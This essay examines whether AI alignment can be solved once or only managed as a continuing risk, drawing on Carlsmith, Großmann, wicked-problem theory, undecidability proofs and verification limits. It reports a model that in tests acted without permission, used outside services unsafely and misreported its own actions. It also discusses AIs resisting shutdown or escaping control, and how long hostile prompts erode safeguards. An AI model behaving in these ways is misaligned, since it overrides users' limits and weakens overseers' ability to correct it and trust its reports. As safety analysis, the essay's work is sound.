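# Managing AI Alignment as a Continuing Risk Instead of Solving It

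## What does it mean to manage alignment rather than solve it?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what the people they answer to intend or value. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether a system tries to accomplish the goal it was given, from value alignment, which is whether it acts reasonably, from general principles, when its instructions conflict or the situation is new to it. Developers train for both, mainly by rewarding behaviour that fits a written specification and by choosing what the model learns from. Pachocki considers generalisation the hard part, because a model learns from a limited set of situations, people then use it in others, and nobody has a satisfactory theory of what carries over.

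OpenAI faced this problem in September 2026, when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, in Digital Trends, reports that in tests the model carried on without asking permission, sometimes used outside tools or services where that could be unsafe, and gave less reliable accounts of what it had done. The two changes are probably linked, since an agent that gives up less easily will also push past more of the barriers it should respect. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "There's a trade-off" and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2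 Astra, less than two months later, as the newsletter writer Zvi noted in *AI #195*.

How people judge this episode depends on what they think alignment is. On the solution view, alignment has an end point that people can reach and recognise, and OpenAI has not reached it. On the management view, alignment is continuing work with no end point, and September was a fairly ordinary month: tests caught a fault, the company held the product back, and later models will have faults of their own. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) states the management view plainly, describing alignment as governance that people have to keep up, never perfectly, for as long as a system is in use. Many people mix the language of the two views. Pachocki, for example, writes that no laboratory has "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. "Solved"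 suggests an end point, but somebody would have to choose what degree is sufficient.

### What "solving" has meant

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, offers an unusually careful definition. He has superintelligent agents in mind, meaning AI systems vastly better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task. People have solved the problem, in his sense, when they meet four conditions together:

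- Safety: they have avoided a loss of control, in which AIs seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended and end up as the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead.
- Benefits: they have access to the main good things that superintelligence could do for them, whether or not they choose to use it that way.
- Creation: they have actually built superintelligent agents.
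- Elicitation: they can safely get those agents to perform as well as they would if they were trying their best at the task.

Creation and Elicitation distinguish solving the problem from other ways of preventing a loss of control, which is the only outcome that counts as failure. If nobody builds superintelligent agents, people have *avoided* the problem, as they are doing at present. If somebody builds them but can safely use them only for, say, mathematical research or in very restrictive environments, people have *handled* it.

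Two requirements that Carlsmith leaves out matter more for this question. He does not require "safety at all scales", the ability to keep building stronger agents safely, up to the most powerful ones possible. He thinks humans today are badly placed to plan that far ahead, and that the first safe superintelligences could help. If those systems tried their hardest and found no safe way to continue, unaided humans would not have found one either. He also does not require "fully competitive safety", under which careful developers could keep pace with even the most reckless rivals. That would mean reducing the extra burden of safety, often called the alignment tax, to nearly nothing. Carlsmith asks only that the burden be low enough for the competition that really exists.

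"Complete alignment" would mean AIs that fully share the values humans would endorse after ideal reflection. The argument for requiring it depends on an older picture in which nobody can contain or correct a superintelligence, so it pursues its goals to an extreme and even a small error in them would be catastrophic. Carlsmith doesn't assume that picture is right. Limits on an AI's options, plain rules such as "don't lie", and the ability to shut it down might each provide some of the safety.

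Another standard is "permanent safety", which means never losing control of AI. Carlsmith admits that it sounds strange to say somebody solved a problem and later failed at it, but he rejects this standard because he thinks it reflects a wish to control the future too tightly. His definition does not require safety even for the first few decades. A laboratory could solve alignment and humanity could still lose control days later, because a less careful developer's AI was already loose.

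The end point Carlsmith describes is a milestone, and he is open about the work that would remain after it. Much of the criticism of "solving alignment" is aimed at the idea of permanent safety, which he does not defend. "It is not for us to solve the whole future", he writes, and most people who favor managing alignment would agree.

### Four claims behind "alignment is never finished"

The slogan that alignment is never finished can express at least four claims. People tend to conflate them, though each can be true while the others are false.

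One reason to treat alignment as a continuing task is that values change. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that even if people broadly agreed on values today, public attitudes and laws would keep changing, and people would have to keep re-examining which uses of AI are acceptable. Somebody can believe this and still be thoroughly optimistic about the engineering. Even if a perfect method for checking a model against a written specification ensured an exact fit each time, somebody would still have to rewrite the specification every few years as values changed and run the check again.

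Another claim is that developers cannot be certain a model is aligned, even if the target never changes. For example, changes in public morals won't affect the rule "never delete a file that the user has not named", but a developer can test whether a model follows it in only a finite number of situations. Pachocki also describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. He concludes that, for now, ways to check an alignment technique are arguably more important than the technique itself. OpenAI's main way of checking is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and he reports that the company can rely on this less and less.

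A third version of the claim is that new capabilities keep creating cases nobody had prepared for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how, during limited internal use of a model trained to work on its own for long stretches, staff saw kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole course of action, and then restored access with limits. Nobody's values had changed, and the old tests may have been adequate for shorter tasks. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who posts as evhub, considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about the future. This version of the claim depends entirely on capabilities continuing to grow, so someone who believed only this version could expect alignment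 to be finished once AI stopped improving.

The last claim is that aligned models do not by themselves make a safe society. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives the example of public comments, applications and legal filings. Submitting hundreds of these was always possible, but it took time and money, and offices came to depend on that limit. AI agents remove it, so an office can be overwhelmed even if every agent does exactly what its user wants. This claim is about how much safety solving alignment would provide, so one can accept it and still expect engineers to solve alignment completely.

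A person could accept all four claims and still not know whether to release a given model. If the target moves, a developer might update often, put changes to a vote, or refuse to build systems whose targets matter that much. People can also draw different conclusions from the lack of certainty. Pachocki infers that companies should slow down until they share common safety bars. Others would halt development until a solution exists, and still others might argue that waiting for certainty is pointless if it never comes. Each of these conclusions needs a further assumption about how much risk is worth bearing.

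### The vocabulary of risk

Safety engineers describe that premise in terms of hazard and risk. A *hazard* is a state of a system that can lead to a loss under some conditions. If a front step is icy, for example, the loss is a broken hip, and the conditions include somebody walking down the step in a hurry. *Risk* combines how likely the loss is with how bad it would be.

Suppose each trip down the step carries a chance *p* of a fall, and the householder makes *n* trips in a winter. If the trips are independent, the chance of at least one fall is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. To take invented numbers, if *p* is 1 in 1,000 and *n* is 300, the chance is about 26%. If salt and a handrail reduce *p* to 1 in 10,000, the chance drops to about 3%. That 3% chance, together with the harm a fall would do, is the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after all chosen safeguards are in place.

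The householder must also decide whether 3% is acceptable. He might accept up to 5% for himself but only 1% for his grandmother, so he has her use the back door. These limits are his *risk tolerance*, which he has to choose because measuring the ice can't determine it.

For GPT-6.1 Astra, the hazard was an agent that had access to outside services and did not reliably ask before acting. Jain's "bar" was a risk tolerance, though Jain put no number on it in the remarks that the press reported. A small failure rate also matters more for a widely used model than for a householder because, as Großmann observes, it still yields many failures when people use a system millions of times. A model that fails once in a million tasks and performs ten million tasks a day (again invented figures) would average ten failures a day.

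### Three statements of the management view

Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, published the fullest academic statement of the position in November 2026. He argues first that alignment is not well defined, because human intentions and values conflict, change over time and partly change in response to AI, so they do not set a single target. Second, even if someone sets a target, alignment is not solvable, because no general method can guarantee that a complex system will meet it across open-ended conditions of use. Third, even if a system meets its target, alignment is not sufficient, because interactions among many systems, people and institutions can still cause severe harm. He concludes that AI safety is an ongoing task that requires continuously monitoring AI's effects on society, instead of relying on one-time certificates, and repeatedly deciding which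 uses to restrict.

Großmann's argument is more moderate than his title suggests. He grants that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, and he still counts alignment as an important form of risk control, but he denies that it can be guaranteed in general. Carlsmith's definition doesn't require such a guarantee. It requires that a loss of control has not happened, which is much weaker than a proof that it cannot happen. If Großmann is right, permanent safety is seriously in doubt, but Carlsmith's milestone is mostly unaffected. Großmann would presumably reply that waiting for this milestone is a mistake, since he fears that waiting for a solution will delay measures that society already needs.

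Nate Sharpe had made the case more informally by May 2025, in *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*. A category mistake treats something as a kind of thing it is not. Sharpe thinks talk of solving alignment does this by assuming that the aims of an AI and of the people around it reduce to a finite list, and that neither the AI nor the people will change. He compares alignment to conditions that people maintain but never complete. Spouses change over twenty years and have to renegotiate. Centuries of economic theory have not made any country's economy immune to recessions, and central banks keep adjusting. States make and break alliances, and the few permanent ones he can think of, such as Monaco's with France, join partners of very unequal power. He suspects that humanity would be the weaker partner in such an alliance with AI. He places AI among the "wicked problems" of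 planning theory, which resist any final answer, but he still wants the best alignment research possible.

These comparisons illustrate the position more than they support it. A problem can be solved even if the solution needs upkeep. Engineers inspect and repaint bridges for as long as the bridges stand, yet nobody calls bridge-building an unsolved problem. One reader who replied to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum made a sharper version of this point, asking whether an automated system that was generally competent at managing, maintaining and negotiating wouldn't itself be the solution. Sharpe gives the start of an answer when he considers letting an advanced AI work out the correct morality for everyone. He objects that nobody could check its work without first assuming that it was aligned, and the same objection applies to an automated manager. But the reader's point does shift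 the disagreement. Both camps can accept an endless process, but they disagree about whether people could ever safely stop checking the machine that runs it.

The third text, *Non-termination*, deserves much less weight. It appeared in February 2026 on LessWrong, a discussion site popular among AI safety researchers, and carries the site's automated rejection notice under a rule against text that language models wrote or helped to write. It is useful only for its list of what one should expect to see if the management view is right, which Großmann and Sharpe do not attempt. Alignment methods would work at first and then need constant revision. Oversight would gradually become symbolic, and people would defer more and more to the way AI systems frame decisions. Regulation would drift under pressure, and the problem would never feel definitively solved. The essay gives only one observation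 that would count against these predictions, namely durable alignment mechanisms that maintain themselves without ongoing adaptation.

Most of that list is consistent with both views. If alignment had a solution that nobody had found yet, there would also be constant revision and no feeling of closure. Only the contrary observation would distinguish the two views, and the essay does not specify how long a mechanism must last to count as durable. A more definite test would be to apply one alignment method, unrevised, to several generations of increasingly capable models. The regression in GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that OpenAI's 2026 methods would fail this test. That failure would not settle much, because a defender of the solution view could still say that the right method has yet to be found. A clear pass would be hard to reconcile with the view that the work can never end.

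## Is alignment a wicked problem with no stopping rule?

Sharpe borrowed a term from city planning when he called AI a wicked problem. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) tried to explain why the American public had turned against planners, social workers and highway engineers just as those professions seemed to be getting good at their jobs. They thought the professions had already dealt with the easier problems, such as paving streets and supplying clean water, where nearly everyone wanted the same thing and experts could concentrate on providing it cheaply. In the problems that remained, such as poverty and crime, people disagreed about the aim, and a remedy in one place could cause worse trouble in another.

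Rittel and Webber call a problem *tame* if it has a clear mission and a clear sign of success, such as solving an equation, working out the structure of an unknown compound or forcing checkmate in five moves. Their examples of *wicked* problems include choosing the route of a freeway, adjusting a tax rate and changing a school curriculum. They use "wicked" to mean tricky and resistant to treatment, not evil. In their view, society never solves these problems and at best re-solves them "over and over again".

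They use poverty to explain why. If poverty means low income, somebody still has to decide whether the cause is a weak economy, a lack of skills or bad health. If it is a lack of skills, part of the problem lies in the schools, and if it is bad health, part lies in the clinics. Anyone who names a cause has already named a remedy, so nobody can write down the whole problem before looking for the answer.

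In alignment, too, the choice of solution depends on how people define the problem. When GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its limits, an engineer who blamed the rewards would have wanted to change the training, one who blamed vague limits would have rewritten the specification, and one who blamed the access would have taken away the outside tools. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) applies this reasoning to AI safety and recommends that people working on safety-critical systems give an honest account of how everyone involved sees the problem and its possible solutions, as a basis for seeking broad agreement.

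### The ten properties

Rittel and Webber list ten properties of wicked problems, which fit alignment unevenly.

| Property | Does alignment fit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No definitive formulation | Partly | Carlsmith gives a definite formulation, but other people start from different ones that suggest different remedies. |
| 2. No stopping rule | Clearly | Passing today's tests does not show that the work can end. |
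| 3. Solutions are good or bad, not true or false | Partly | Whether an agent deleted a file against instructions is a fact. Whether it asks permission too often is a judgement. |
| 4. No immediate or ultimate test | Clearly | Tests cover a sample of situations, and later use can reveal faults that they missed. |
| 5. Every attempt is a one-shot operation | Not for most failures so far | Developers can retrain or withdraw a model. A failure that humanity could not recover from would be different. |
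| 6. No complete list of possible solutions | Clearly | Researchers keep inventing methods, and nobody knows how many remain to be found. |
| 7. Essentially unique | Partly | New capabilities bring new faults, but some methods carry over from one model to the next. |
| 8. A symptom of another problem | Partly | Competition encourages hasty releases, but a model could generalise badly even if its developer had no rivals. |
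| 9. Several explanations, each with its own remedy | Partly | Developers can test some explanations by changing one part of the training and comparing the results. |
| 10. The planner has no right to be wrong | Partly | A researcher can try a method that fails in the laboratory. A company that releases an unsafe model may harm people. |

Alignment is most like a wicked problem in that it is hard to know whether a solution works. The theory's assumption that mistakes can't be undone fits alignment least well.

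### When does an AI developer stop?

A chess player who has forced checkmate knows the work is over, but a planner working on crime gets no such signal. Rittel and Webber draw this conclusion from the poverty example. If understanding a problem and solving it are the same activity, a planner can always understand it a little better, because the chain of causes has no end. Planners stop for reasons outside the problem, when they run out of time, money or patience and call the plan good enough.

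AI developers stop for the same outside reasons: a launch date arrives, the testing budget runs out, or a rival releases something. With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI let its test results override its launch date, which is better than stopping because the date has arrived. But OpenAI had also set the passing standard, and a model that met it would have been good enough to release, which is a weaker claim than being aligned.

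A developer could try to replace patience with a calculation. Let *q* be the chance that another week of testing finds a serious fault, *H* the harm that finding it before release would prevent, and *C* the cost of a week's delay. Testing should then continue as long as

*q* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *H* is $50 million and *C* is $800,000. If *q* is 2%, another week of testing is worth $1 million, which is more than *C*, so the developer should continue. As testers find fewer new faults, *q* falls. At 1%, another week is worth only $500,000, so the developer should stop.

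This is a usable rule for ending a round of tests, but it doesn't show that the model has no faults left. *q* is also very hard to estimate, because it concerns faults that nobody has found yet. The company pays for the delay while other people bear much of the harm, so a company that counts only its own losses will stop testing too early.

Stopping is less final for most AI developers than for planners. Once a city has built a freeway, it has to live with the route. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor it, retrain it or withdraw it, as OpenAI did when it paused internal access to its long-horizon model. A company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) gives up most of this control, since anyone can keep a copy.

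A stopping rule has to establish both that people have solved the problem and that they can stop working on it. Carlsmith's milestone is the best candidate, but its four conditions establish only that the problem is solved, since he accepts that people could meet them all and lose control days later. So alignment has no stopping rule even on this unusually careful version of the solution view.

A solved problem can still need upkeep, as bridges do. Whether alignment has a stopping rule therefore matters less than whether the remaining work would be routine, like repainting a bridge, or would need new discoveries for each new generation of models.

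Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in his textbook, the AI Safety Book, that AI safety is a wicked problem that will probably need ongoing, coordinated effort, rather than a mathematical puzzle that people can solve once and for all. His reason comes from the study of complex systems. The book's *Complex Systems for AI Safety* explains that new properties can "switch on" as a system grows, so a small system that works safely does not guarantee a safe large one. OpenAI's experience with long-horizon models fits this, because the company needed new tests and a new kind of monitoring. That experience is evidence about the methods developers have now, though, and a better method might carry over to larger models without such additions.

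### "Super wicked" problems and the governance of AI

Gruetzemacher (2018), in *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems*, also applies the idea to AI policy, a broader subject than alignment. He considers how society should prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people across most intellectual work. He treats this as the hardest of several problems that make each other worse. For example, automation could cause mass unemployment, which could bring to power a government that cares little about AI safety.

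The term "super wicked" comes from work on climate change by Levin and colleagues, who added four features to the original idea:

- Time is running out.
- No central authority exists.
- The people trying to end the problem are also causing it.
- People choose small benefits now despite strong evidence of harm later.

Gruetzemacher finds all four in AGI, though his arguments vary in strength. To show that time was running out, he cited a survey in which most experts expected AGI within 100 years, which is weak evidence of urgency. He is more convincing when he argues that people who want to end the problem also cause it. His example was customers, whose purchases help to pay for further development, but AI laboratories are a clearer case. Pachocki, for example, is chief scientist at one of the companies he wants to slow down.

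He also argues that AI differs from climate change because everyone gains from cooperating on climate, while some do not gain from cooperating on AI. This contrast is doubtful, because a country that depends on oil exports can lose from a climate agreement, and no country gains from an AI that escapes human control.

Most of Gruetzemacher's advice concerns communication. He wants developers to be open about control methods and risk analysis, and he proposes a digital platform where everyone affected could map their disagreements. He also warns against spending resources on a full solution when an adequate one would be enough.

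Doker (2025), in *The Wicked Nature of AGI*, applies each of the ten properties to the governance of AGI. Doker says that nobody had applied the theory to AGI before, overlooking Gruetzemacher's paper. Doker also reinterprets the missing stopping rule to mean that the development of AGI has no natural end, since an AGI might choose its own goals and continue to improve, whereas Rittel and Webber meant that the people working on a problem can't tell when they have finished. Rittel and Webber's claim can be true without Doker's, because if AI progress halted tomorrow, developers might still not know whether their existing models were safe enough.

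Doker concludes that regulators should accept imperfect strategies, start before AGI exists, and keep revising the rules as the technology changes. This would include international coordination and regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test systems under a regulator's supervision. The advice is reasonable, but most of it would also suit a tame problem with high stakes and a changing technology, so it depends little on calling alignment wicked.

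### Is the concept too loose to be useful?

Arrhenius and Roussos, in *The wicked, wicked problems*, think the label is of very little use in any field. They say several of the ten criteria are so vague that either every social problem or almost none counts as wicked, depending on how broadly the criteria are read. *Wicked Problems*, a post on LessWrong, takes the narrow reading to its limit and opens with the claim that nothing is a wicked problem. Other scholars have tried to repair the definition, but Arrhenius and Roussos say the many competing versions have made it even harder to know what someone means by the word.

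The table above gives this complaint some support, because "partly" is the most common answer and a stricter or more generous judge could change several rows. The properties also overlap. Doker observes that a final test would need both a definitive formulation and a criterion for success, so the fourth property largely follows from the first two. Counting how many properties fit therefore proves little. Gruetzemacher, following the management scholar John Camillus, treats the properties as aids to judgement and denies that they are a set of tests.

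Arrhenius and Roussos also argue that the contrast between tame and wicked problems depends on an outdated picture of engineering and science. Rittel and Webber were reacting to planners of the 1960s who hoped to define a problem completely and then compute the answer. Scientists often work without clear criteria for success. Climate modellers, for example, disagree about how much the planet would eventually warm for a given rise in carbon dioxide, and their technical choices affect policy. Social scientists have also learned to test remedies. Poverty was Rittel and Webber's own example of a wicked problem, and Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee won the 2019 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for field experiments on ways to reduce it.

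This objection weakens the case for calling alignment "wicked" more than the case for managing it as a continuing risk. If ordinary engineers also work without a final test, then alignment can lack one and still be an engineering problem. *Reckoning with the wicked problems of nuclear technology* (2024) describes a university course that illustrates all ten properties of wicked problems with nuclear examples, and people have been running nuclear plants for decades. Hendrycks's AI Safety Book includes a middle category that the original contrast lacks. It classes drawing up a school timetable as a puzzle, because all the information is there at the start, and plastic pollution as a wicked problem. A refrigerator that no longer cools is in the middle category, called simply a "problem", because somebody has to find the fault but people understand refrigerators well enough to fix it.

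Some parts of alignment are tame problems, with a definite formulation, a true-or-false answer for each test and a stopping rule. Suppose a developer wants a model to follow the rule "never delete a file that the user has not named" and will accept at most one violation in 10,000 tasks. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no violation in *n* independent test tasks would be less than (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches about 30,000. The developer can therefore decide in advance to stop after 30,000 clean runs, provided that the test tasks resemble the ones users will set.

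The developer could also put a small program between the model and the file system to block any deletion not on the user's list. Russell Ackoff, a systems theorist whom Gruetzemacher discusses, would say this *dissolves* the problem, because it changes the situation so that the model's choice no longer matters.

The difficulty returns when the task is broader. A user who asks an agent to "clean up this folder" names no files but clearly wants some deleted. An agent could also overwrite a file with an empty one, or write a script that deletes it next week. Somebody has to decide which of these actions break the rule, and 30,000 runs on simpler tasks provide little evidence about any of them.

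Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, where alignment is the third problem, see hope for partial solutions to "suitably sharpened versions" of the problems. A sharpened version may omit what people cared about, which is the risk Rittel and Webber had in mind when they called it morally objectionable to tame a wicked problem prematurely.

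### One-shot operations and trial and error

The fifth property creates a difficulty for anyone who argues that alignment should be managed because it is wicked. If every attempt is a one-shot operation, no one can learn by trial and error. A city can't build a freeway to see how it works and then cheaply put the neighbourhood back. Yet managing alignment is largely trial and error, in which developers release a model, watch what happens and correct it. The AI Safety Book states that making AI systems safe will probably require trial and error, and later in the same chapter calls AI safety a wicked problem. Doker likewise warns that mistakes may be irreversible but recommends governance by repeated revision.

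Rittel and Webber, whom some people cite in support of continuous management, were sceptical of something close to it. They describe an ideal planning system that continually searches for goals, monitors conditions and feeds back information so that planners can correct their errors. They call this system unattainable and doubt whether it is desirable.

One response is that the fifth property does not apply to most AI failures so far. Doker recalls Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Users fed it racist messages, it began posting offensive ones of its own within hours, and Microsoft shut it down. The episode was embarrassing, but the company could learn from it. Doker argues that a version of Tay with general intelligence might resist being shut down, which could make the mistake permanent.

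Whether alignment has the fifth property of wicked problems, that there is no chance to learn by trial and error, depends on what a system can do and whether people can still stop it. Trial and error works for today's chatbots because their mistakes are easier to undo than a freeway. The property would hold fully for a failure that humanity could not recover from, because nobody would be left to learn from it. The case for managing alignment by trial and error therefore weakens the more fully alignment fits the definition of a wicked problem.

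## Can alignment ever be guaranteed once and for all?

A developer who sees 30,000 clean test runs still knows little about how the system will handle tasks of a different kind. A mathematical proof could give more assurance because it can cover infinitely many cases. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program, which people trust because somebody can prove that it puts every possible list in order. If somebody could prove that an AI system behaves as intended in every case, developers would know when they could stop working on its alignment.

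People give two reasons to doubt that alignment can ever be guaranteed once and for all. One is that computers provably can't answer certain questions about programs. The other is that new ways of thinking will keep emerging, and no plan made in advance can deal with them all.

### Why no program can check every program

Some programs, such as one that counts down from ten, eventually stop, and others run forever. A program that looks for an even number above two that isn't the sum of two primes will stop only if such a number exists, and mathematicians have spent centuries trying to find out whether one does. The problem of determining whether a program will stop is called the *halting problem*. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no general procedure can solve it for every program and every input.

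The usual proof today starts by assuming that a program *H* always correctly predicts whether a program will eventually stop. A programmer could then write a second program that runs *H* on its own code and does the opposite of what *H* predicts, looping forever if *H* predicts that it will stop and stopping if *H* predicts that it will run forever. *H* is wrong about this program either way, so *H* cannot exist.

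The halting problem affects safety because a programmer can make a forbidden action wait for another program to finish:

```
def tidy_up(other_program, data):
    run(other_program, data)   # sealed off, so it can't touch any files
    delete_all_files()
```

1. Suppose somebody has a checker that reads any program and always answers correctly whether it will ever delete all the files.
2. Take any program whose halting is in doubt and put it in the place of `other_program`.
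3. If that program stops, the computer moves on to the next line and deletes everything. If it runs forever, the computer never gets to the deletion.
4. The checker's answer about `tidy_up` therefore also tells us whether the other program stops.
5. No procedure can do that for every program, so the checker can't exist.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice showed that the same holds for any property of what a program does that some programs have and others lack. Behaving acceptably is such a property, if someone can define it.

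The result only rules out a single checker that is right about every program. It doesn't rule out checking a particular one. If `other_program` counts down from ten, anyone can see that `tidy_up` will delete the files. These proofs also use a very strict standard of acceptable behaviour. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) explicitly adopts the convention that one violation on one input makes a program misaligned.

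### Superintelligence and arbitrary programs

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this argument to AI systems far smarter than any human. It assumes a best case in which people can contain the AI perfectly and only need to decide when it is safe to let it act. To decide this, they need a procedure that predicts, from the AI's program and the state of the world, whether running the program would harm humans. The paper proves that no such procedure works in every case, using a program much like `tidy_up` but with harm to humans in place of the deletion.

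To extend the argument to superintelligence, they must also assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program on any input. They support this by quoting Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), accepts the proof but rejects this assumption. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, engineers study particular programs, which they can write to be easier to check. An AI's builders could design it not to run arbitrary programs. In `tidy_up`, for example, a programmer could limit `other_program` to a million steps and cancel the deletion if the program hadn't finished by then. A checker could then run the million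 steps and see what happens.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated a reply like this, arguing that restricted programs would be useless against problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change. But their proof does not support this claim about what useful AI requires. CSER has the stronger argument, though it also warns that complex programs may still have consequences nobody can predict in practice.

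The paper's concessions support the management view more than the rest of the paper does. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people could use approximate methods, which would leave a residual risk in the form of "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". They also point out that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't set off a nuclear war, yet people reasonably open apps every day. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but admit that computability theory can't settle the question.

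They also discuss the "busy beaver", a small abstract computer that writes as many symbols as possible for its size before it stops. No general method identifies every busy beaver. When the paper appeared, mathematicians had found the answer for machines with up to four internal states, and others have since settled the case of five. Each size is a finite problem, but the methods must become more complicated without limit as the machines grow. If checking AI is like this, developers could succeed with every generation of models and still need new ideas for the next one.

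### What a checker has to give up

Real computers have finite memory, which is a serious objection to all of these proofs. As *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) acknowledges, a machine with *M* bits of memory has at most 2^*M* states, so in principle a checker could go through all of them. In practice this doesn't help much, because a machine with only 300 bits has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

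The question for real systems is therefore how long checking takes. Agarwal grants that today's language models, which have limited context and numerical precision, fall outside Rice's theorem. The result that applies to them is that checking properties of neural networks is NP-hard. This means that no known method avoids an explosive growth in running time in the worst cases, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Agarwal concludes that no checker can have all three of these properties:

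- *Soundness*: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- *Completeness*: it never rejects an aligned one.
- *Tractability*: its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system.

A checker can have any two of soundness, completeness and speed. Exact solvers are sound and complete for suitable properties of small networks, but can take exponentially long. A cautious checker can be sound and fast if it certifies behaviour only on a limited range of inputs. A checker that approves everything is complete and fast but useless. Agarwal also puts benchmark scores and red-teaming (in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour) in this last group, since they are quick and broadly applicable but can pass a misaligned model.

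Agarwal also argues that a sound and fast checker can't be complete, because it can try only finitely many inputs, and two systems could agree on all of them and differ elsewhere. In Agarwal's example, a system answers 1 to any number above its threshold and 0 to the rest, and it counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Tests at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 can't distinguish an aligned system with a threshold of 0.04 from a misaligned one with a threshold of 0.06.

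This is a poor example, because a tester who knows the standard can try an input of exactly 0.05. An answer of 1 means the threshold is below 0.05, and only a threshold of exactly 0.05 would cause a mistake. Agarwal's bound on how many aligned systems a checker must miss assumes the least favourable limit for the chosen tests. The point is more convincing for a language model, since nobody knows which inputs to try.

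The proof also assumes that a checker learns about a system only by trying inputs, but developers can read their own model's weights. Agarwal's own experiment uses a method that does this to calculate guaranteed limits on the output for a whole region of inputs at once. The rule being checked was that a network with 32 hidden units must output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square of inputs. The method certified 49% of the square, an area that contains infinitely many inputs. It was inconclusive on the larger regions, but that doesn't establish a limit on all checkers. An exact solver could probably handle so small a network, and the network may have broken the rule somewhere, since it was accurate on only 95% of a grid of points.

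NP-hardness still applies to checkers that read the weights, but it concerns the worst cases. Großmann, who relies on several of these results, agrees that they don't make every restricted system hard to verify. These criticisms don't undermine Agarwal's practical advice that anyone making a safety claim should specify which of the three properties the test gives up and what the claim does and doesn't cover. Agarwal calls this "structured risk management", which is close to the management view, though someone hoping for a partial solution could follow the same advice.

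### Behaviour that training makes rare

Training bad behaviour out of a model may not avoid the checking problem. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue that making a behaviour rare is not enough to protect against a hostile user. They treat a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one. A prompt changes the balance between them because the model continues in the manner of whichever component was more likely to have produced the prompt.

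Suppose, using invented numbers, that the bad component starts with a weight of one in a million and is ten times as likely as the good one to produce each sentence of a hostile prompt. After six sentences the two are about even, and after eight the bad component is ahead by 100 to 1. If training made the bad component's starting weight a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only three more sentences to get the same result.

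The theorem assumes that the two components differ enough for a prompt to favour one of them, that the model's weights stay fixed, and that the user can write a long enough prompt. Wolf and colleagues therefore suggest that limiting prompt length could help in theory. They tested the mechanism on a version of Llama 2, one of Meta's language models, and its behaviour got worse as the hostile prompts got longer. However, they had to train a second model to stand in for the bad component, because nobody can extract the real one.

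If training removed a behaviour completely, the theorem wouldn't apply. It also covers only what the model writes, so a separate program that blocks any deletion not on an approved list would still work, however cleverly somebody prompted the model.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building AI systems in a way that lets people prove properties of them. They want the most dangerous systems to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and they don't think testing alone can show that a system meets them. For example, evaluators examined ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They use bridges as an example of how theory can help. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering knowledge later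 cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

Their proposal has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that other people can audit. It shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

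This gets around Rice's theorem because the verifier can reject any program whose safety it can't decide. If it rejects a version of `tidy_up`, the programmer adds a step limit or takes out the deletion and tries again. In Agarwal's terms, the verifier gives up completeness, so it rejects some safe designs. That is reasonable if enough useful ones pass.

Whether enough would pass is much less certain, because the proof is only as good as the world model and the specification. Suppose a developer proves that an agent deletes only files the user has named. The user names an old draft in a shared folder, the agent deletes it, and a syncing service then removes the copies on four colleagues' computers. The proof is correct, but the world model did not include the syncing service.

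Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every potential effect relevant to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible. That seems achievable for a file system. For an agent that gives medical advice or negotiates contracts, the model would have to cover how people react. Großmann considers it a strong assumption that a model can be accurate enough in an open and changing environment.

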